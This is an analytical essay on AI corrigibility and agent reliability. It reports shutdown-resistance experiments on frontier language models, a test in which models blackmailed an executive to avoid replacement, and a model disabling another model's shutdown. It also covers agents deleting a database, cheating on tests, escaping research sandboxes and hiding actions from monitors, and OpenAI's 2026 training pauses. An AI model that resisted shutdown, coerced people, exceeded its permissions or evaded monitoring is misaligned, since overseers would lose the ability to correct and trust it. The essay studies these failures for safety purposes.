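*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a harsher example. CIRL is the value-learning framework behind the game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and advises the robot. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot's reward function turns the −50 into +54. A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever the human says, because its reward function scores both outcomes above 1. In 5% of all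 cases the robot therefore loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The most it can gain is 2, so people would do better not to run it.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding obedience helps because the human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This works only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the instruction applies.

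Compensating the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the designers offer a large reward, a healthy robot shuts down too and does no work. If they offer exactly the reward that the robot would have earned after reaching the button, even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, but they don't recommend making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure is of little use. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues argue that a robot with a perfect model of people should sometimes disobey, since it can then do better than one that follows every order. Until such models exist, they want designers to err on the side of obedience. They also found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out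 something people care about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extra features. They therefore suggest giving robots a richer model than seems necessary.

Carey prefers to make shutdown depend on one small, verifiable component rather than on the entire reward model being correct. A shield outside the policy follows the same principle. Another approach is to train the system to defer. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Paul Christiano has proposed that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could make accepting correction a stable trait.

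Carey's objection seems right about what a stop button is for. People need it most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and such a mistake can also affect the robot's uncertainty. *Human Control* (2023) gives demanding conditions under which a value-learning system will accept shutdown. For example, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. The system must also know what the human has observed, but a household robot often won't know whether its owner has seen the child behind the door.

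### Advice and takeover during learning

People can also correct a system while it is still learning. In the methods that García and Fernández survey, either the learner asks a teacher for advice or the teacher watches and steps in. A learner might ask when all its actions have similar estimated values, which suggests that it doesn't know what to do. Asking only when unsure takes little of the teacher's time, but it shares a weakness with the off-switch game, because a learner that is confidently wrong won't ask.

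A teacher who watches every action can catch mistakes the learner makes with confidence, but this takes much more attention. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the attention needed. A person watches the learner at first and blocks dangerous actions, then a network trained to imitate the person's decisions takes over.

The person can still have to watch for a long time at first. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the network needs 1,000 examples, the person has to watch 10 million actions. At one second each, this takes about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks. Dangerous actions also become rarer as the learner improves, so each new example takes longer to collect. And the network may miss dangers that the person never had to block.

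A learner can partly compensate for a missing teacher by avoiding actions with unpredictable results. García and Fernández describe a measure by Gehring and Precup for this purpose, which is confusingly called *controllability*. After each step, the learner computes the error $\delta_t$, the difference between the value it expected and the value its latest experience implies, and updates

$$C(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow C(s_t,a_t)-\alpha'\left(|\delta_t|+C(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

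so that $C$ settles near minus the average size of the error. The learner then chooses actions by $Q+\omega C$, where $\omega$ sets how strongly it prefers predictable ones. On a floor that is sometimes wet, the errors are large, $C$ is very negative and the robot tends to go elsewhere. This says nothing about whether a person can stop the robot. An action can even have high controllability and always end in disaster, as long as the disaster is always equally bad.

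### Do language models accept shutdown?

Language models can read that someone is about to shut them down, even if they never encountered a stop button in training. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems and, partway through, received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to keep answering.

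According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the user also said that this instruction took priority over all others.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports far worse figures for Grok 4, whose rate of resisting shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. These figures probably differ from the others because the instruction was in a different place. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is unfortunate because developers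 often put their safety rules in the system prompt.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test that a team at Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save the finished answers, so its rates aren't comparable with those from Palisade, the organisation behind the earlier study. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trials.

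| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 trials each. By the rule of three, these results are compatible with failure rates of up to 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the OpenAI models.

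Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In 89% of the failures that occurred despite the instruction to allow shutdown, the reasoning included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. Palisade also found that clearer wording generally reduced resistance, but Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers think ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation".

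Some commenters on the DeepMind post argued instead that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as theorists had feared, and that a prompt that stops it in one situation won't stop it in the next. One of the researchers replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because developers can add limits to the prompt. The two sides mostly agree about the data but disagree about whether written limits will keep working as developers train models on longer tasks.

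A 2025 test by Anthropic fits the ambiguity explanation less well. Models with access to a fictional company's emails learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most models blackmailed the executive even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the setup.

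Thorstad warns against reading much into the Palisade results. They come from one study of one harmless task, a single model accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown, and clearer instructions reduced it. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but they are less reassuring for a company that runs Grok 4 and relies on the stop instruction in its system prompt.

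None of these experiments compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show that this training causes resistance. The closest evidence is a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, which *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises. In questionnaires, models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. But a model's questionnaire answers may differ from its behaviour when it uses tools, and neither proves that it has a goal of self-preservation.

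### Staying within authorised scope

A model may accept its own shutdown and still take unauthorised actions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, and that companies almost never write such prompts. Song, who led the new tests, told Fortune that her prompts did not stress the goal's importance.

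## Why capability runs ahead of predictability and controllability in deployed systems

In the shutdown tests, the models that resisted most were also the most capable. Capability evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits, though the problem might still shrink as models improve. Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether this happens, because they measure only how many tasks an agent completes.

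### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web searches, files and code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

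Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work. These tests produced twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
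| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for work that is correct, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

"Predictability" here means only how well an agent forecasts its own success, not how well people can forecast its actions.

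The most instructive metric is outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. Consider two agents, each with an accuracy of 50%. One solves half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so every $\hat p_t$ is 1 or 0 and its score is 1. The other solves each task half the time, so its score is 0. People can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent. With the inconsistent one, they have a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts at a task, but only a 3% chance of five successes.

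The 2026 conference version of the study corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this metric. Even after the correction, chance alone would give the inconsistent agent an average score of about 0.2, because each task is attempted only five times. The score also gives full credit for consistent failure. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time, while one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0. An improving agent can therefore look less consistent for a while. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of accuracy, but that isn't quite true of this one.

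### What improved and what didn't

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, though smaller models may also score as consistent because they fail every time. Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning caused more trouble, especially on GAIA.

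Recent models' confidence was noticeably closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Serious violations were rare on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

However, nearly all the models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating correct work from incorrect work. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, by a modest margin. An airline usually couldn't have relied on its agent's confidence to decide which refunds a person should double-check.

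The study covers only two benchmarks, with a single software setup for each, and leaves out deliberate attacks. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers turned off random word choice where possible, so agents in ordinary use could be less consistent than these results suggest. Accuracy and reliability also have different scales, so a 30-point rise in one and a 10-point rise in the other doesn't mean the first improved three times as fast, though the lack of progress on GAIA doesn't depend on that comparison.

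Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, despite the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and people keep setting harder ones. Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how easy it is to predict which tasks they will fail.

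This answer is convincing for difficult tasks, but less so for tasks that agents have nearly mastered. At 99.9% accuracy, $C_{\text{out}}$ can't fall below 0.996, so it can barely vary. The severity of the remaining failures then matters more. For aircraft, the US aviation regulator's target is at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low to measure with a benchmark of 165 tasks.

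Several explanations for the slow progress are possible, and each one implies a different remedy.

### Averages and rare disasters

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which a rare harm barely changes. The learner also has to encounter a harm before it can learn from the penalty. If a disaster happens in one episode in a million, there is about a 90% chance that it never occurs in a training run of 100,000 episodes, and then the size of the penalty makes no difference. Testing has the same difficulty. By the rule of three, 100,000 test episodes without a disaster show only that the disaster rate is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

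The Princeton results partly fit this explanation. Overconfidence and wrong refunds happen often enough for developers to measure them and train against them, and both have become less common. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers did this on purpose, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

The focus on averages explains why training overlooks rare disasters better than it explains inconsistency, such as an agent handling a refund correctly one day and wrongly the next. Inconsistency isn't rare. An agent that solves a task half the time produces plenty of successes to reinforce, so reinforcement learning ought to make it more consistent, at least on the tasks it trains on.

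Developers could test the explanation by adding many rare dangerous situations to training. If the agent still failed in them as often as before, the lack of examples wasn't the main cause. The explanation would also be weaker if rare failures declined as fast as common ones in models that had never trained on those situations.

### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

A more capable learner is better at finding gaps in its reward, as Pan's experiments with larger networks and Gao's over-optimisation curves illustrate. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed theoretically in 2021 that if a reward covers only some of the things people care about, then under plausible assumptions, optimising it far enough does more harm than good, and the harm has no upper limit.

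This would explain why a newer model can be more capable and yet behave worse. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, is a possible example. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. But a decline between two versions doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

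The falling number of rule violations in the Princeton study is compatible with this finding, despite the apparent conflict, if developers fix the flaws they know about while stronger models find new ones. τ-bench checks a short list of known rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, so it would detect the fixes but miss most of the new exploits.

A fair test would be to train increasingly capable models against the same grader. If the stronger models cheated less, this explanation would be wrong, or at least much less general than it looks. Another test would be to fix flaws in the rewards and check whether unauthorised actions become rarer.

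### No model of an open environment

Shields and other methods with provable guarantees need a model of the environment that covers every effect relevant to safety, and nobody has one for the internet. If this limitation matters in practice, agents should be more reliable in closed environments than in open ones.

The larger gains on τ-bench are consistent with this. The airline simulation has a fixed set of tools, and each action has a definite result, so a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few sensible tool calls. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers ran them, so this is weak evidence. A better test would give agents the same tasks with open and with restricted tools. If the restrictions made no difference, the explanation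 would be much less convincing.

To guarantee how a policy will behave, engineers need both an accurate model of its environment and a calculation small enough to carry out. A computer can simulate the rules of Go perfectly, but the Go program KataGo still lost to much weaker opponents. Go has more than $10^{170}$ legal positions, so nobody can check how a policy would play in all of them.

### Longer tasks and wider permissions

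When an agent gets better, people give it harder work and more access. It can then fail more often even though it makes fewer mistakes. If each action goes wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An agent that makes one mistake per 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake in a job that takes 100 actions. Suppose its successor makes only one mistake per 10,000 actions, but its owner gives it jobs that take 2,000 actions. The chance of at least one mistake per job rises to 18%.

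OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff made limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they found failures that none of its existing tests had caught. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the whole course of a task before restoring limited access. OpenAI notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is the company's own account, but it has little reason to invent failures that its tests missed.

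Wider use can also remove the person who used to catch mistakes. When a programmer reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant, a bad suggestion is usually just annoying. Rabanser and colleagues think this is how coding assistants became so popular despite their imperfect reliability. If the same model runs overnight with access to a company's servers, nobody reviews its actions before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without asking its user to confirm.

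If changed use is the cause, new models should be safer than old ones on the old tasks with the old permissions, and most new failures should come from longer jobs and wider access. Developers could check this in their own records. If a new model failed more often when its tasks and permissions hadn't changed, they would have to look for the cause in the model.

### Competition

A company that spends more time on safety work than its rivals may lose customers. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave safety testers only days to examine its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped the company find a good balance. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that, in the same month, OpenAI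 reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment didn't raise the overall risk.

In 2026 OpenAI paused training and withheld a model, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done, but its statements also describe competitive pressure. According to the Greek business site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports. One would expect a company to want rules that bind everyone if it feared losing ground by being careful alone.

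Competition can't fully explain the gap, though, because it also exists where there is hardly any commercial pressure. Academic researchers trying to keep simulated robots within a safety limit often fail, and several serious attempts to fix KataGo's weakness have left it open to new attacks. Competition may determine how many known precautions a company takes, but some of the precautions needed haven't been invented yet. If binding rules gave every developer the same amount of time for safety and the gap didn't narrow, competition would turn out to be a minor cause.

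### Are more capable agents harder to predict?

Some writers think unpredictability follows from capability itself. Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that people can't accurately predict what a system more intelligent than they are will do. A later version of the argument uses the concepts of reinforcement learning:

1. To act well in a complicated world, an agent needs a good model of that world, and a more intelligent agent has a better one.
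2. The agent's actions depend on its model, so predicting them requires predicting what the model says.
3. A less intelligent observer has a worse model and therefore can't predict the more intelligent agent.

People can still predict that such an agent will succeed. An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost sure of losing, but can't reliably predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could predict them could play equally well.

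The conclusion is too strong, because an observer doesn't need to understand the world as well as the agent does. The observer can run a copy of the agent in a good simulator or read its plan, as Chung and colleagues did with their game-playing agents. But a copy is a poor guide to what the agent will do on the live internet unless someone can copy the websites too, and a written plan may leave out an important step.

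Skill can also make an agent easier to predict. A beginner at noughts and crosses may put a mark anywhere, while an expert will always block an opponent who is about to complete a row. Skill narrows the choice when one action is clearly best. But when there are many good ways to do a job, a more capable agent may know more of them and so be harder to predict.

Suppose a task takes ten decisions, each with three equally good options, and the agent picks among them at random. It succeeds every time, but there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible sequences of actions, and an observer can't predict which one it will take. Now suppose that one of the thirty options also deletes a backup. The agent will delete the backup in a third of its runs, and its success rate will still be 100%.

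In this example, the forecast of success is perfect but doesn't cover what happens to the backup. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests raised the same problem, since someone could have forecast a high score without foreseeing how the model would get it. For safety, people need to know whether an agent will do something they want to avoid. They may be able to rule those things out without predicting anything else, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete backups, but this only works for harms that somebody thought of.

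In the Princeton study, larger models often varied more between attempts, which offers some support for the idea that capable agents have more ways to do a job. This variation isn't the same as being hard to predict, since a model that always took the same steps could still surprise everyone the first time. A direct test would ask the same people to forecast the actions of weaker and stronger models on the same tasks.

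### Walking robots, cooling systems and plasma

Reinforcement learning has also produced systems that people manage fairly well. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk over rough ground, and it walked over real mud, snow and rubble that the simulation had not included. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the cooling at two commercial sites, which reduced energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. The same year, Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained a policy in a physics simulator and used it to shape plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The policy adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

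| System | What it can change | Model of the effects | Likely worst failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | The positions of its joints | Physics simulator with varied ground | It falls or hits someone | Emergency stop |
| Cooling controller | Temperatures, pumps and fans | Physics and past operating data | Equipment overheats | Conventional controller |
| Plasma controller | Coil voltages | Physics simulator | The plasma touches the wall | End the experiment |
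| Language-model agent | Whatever its tools and passwords reach | None that covers every effect | Hard to put a limit on | Pause it or cut off its access |

The robot, the cooling controller and the plasma controller did not need mathematical proof or constant human supervision to be manageable. According to the survey by Schoellig and colleagues, the usual method for training walking robots has no built-in safety guarantee. Constant supervision would also be impractical, because nobody can step in 10,000 times a second.

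A more important reason is that these policies can do very few things. A plasma controller outputs 19 voltages, and engineers can set limits on them in separate equipment. It can't send an email, change its own logs or persuade an operator to leave it running. A language-model agent may be able to interfere with its logs if it has access to the computer that records them.

Engineers could also simulate the conditions of use, and they knew where the simulation was unreliable. Degrave and colleagues, for example, discouraged their policy from entering regions that their simulator described poorly. The designers of a web agent can't identify which parts of the internet a simulation would describe poorly.

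Failures were tolerable too. A plasma experiment in this reactor lasts a few seconds at most, and engineers design the machine to survive a lost plasma. In a cooling system, temperatures change slowly, which leaves time to switch to another controller. Google took advantage of this in its own data centres. In 2018, it announced that a learning system was choosing cooling settings there every five minutes. The centres' existing control systems checked each choice, and operators could take over at any time.

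This comparison has a selection effect, because engineers tend to use reinforcement learning on machines only where they can contain the failures. A walking robot would be much harder to manage in a crowded nursery than in a field of rubble. A narrow system such as a cooling controller also has few uses, whereas people buy language-model agents because they can do many different things. Developers can make an agent easier to manage by giving it fewer tools, keeping it in a closed environment or requiring human approval, but each of these makes it less useful.

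### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and expand monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI also acted because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. In August, OpenAI said that many Astra training and testing jobs would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

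Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer. Its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. It later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said this decision was independent of any safety incidents, so the delay shouldn't count as a response to agents acting without permission.

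In September, despite OpenAI's repairs over the summer, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning restarted on October 1, eleven days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

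The Tribune reports that OpenAI publicly said it had fixed these flaws and had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring detecting them. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that monitoring would detect. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

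The pauses show that people can still halt these systems' training, which is an important kind of controllability, but each of OpenAI's pauses came after an agent had already got out. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. It now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This makes training more like a plasma experiment, where the equipment limits what a bad policy can do.

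The restriction may also widen the difference between training and use, because a model trained without access to the live internet may first use it after deployment. To address this, OpenAI gives models more access in stages, with a safety review before each stage.

### A safety case before each training run

In aviation and nuclear power, an operator often has to argue that a system is safe before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, these documents would be as thorough as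 a safety case.

Safety cases usually cover deployment, whereas OpenAI's guidelines cover only training. That focus makes sense after the events of the summer, because a language model that learns by acting through tools can harm outsiders before its release, much as a physical robot can break things while it learns.

The guidelines address several of the causes of unreliability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists these recommendations among others:

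- *Rewards.* Developers should check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit a grader.
- *Hidden reasoning.* Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions.
- *Awareness of tests.* Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop above a set level.
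- *Records.* They should store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

An alert about a dangerous action goes to a person on call. If that person doesn't respond in time, the run pauses automatically, so the safe outcome doesn't depend on someone being awake. The monitor should miss as few dangerous actions as possible, but this means it will raise many false alarms, like the predictors that Chung and colleagues studied. The person on call may then start to dismiss alerts without looking at them.

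The guidelines are also meant to limit wishful thinking within the company. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an employee outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the argument, the company pauses every run that relied on it. After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

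These procedures are sensible, but the people with a veto work for the company that loses money from the delay. A safety case also needs evidence about how a model will behave in new conditions, and tests of earlier versions provide only some of it. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft manufacturer can reuse much of what it learned from its previous aircraft. Thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks that carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

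Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to the same blog post. By December 2026, OpenAI was also proposing shared capability thresholds. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a threshold. InfoCom reports that the first threshold's requirements would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

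To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next in a text of $N$ pieces. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning, the training that worries OpenAI most, produces much of that gain, so it could make a model far more capable while hardly changing its perplexity.
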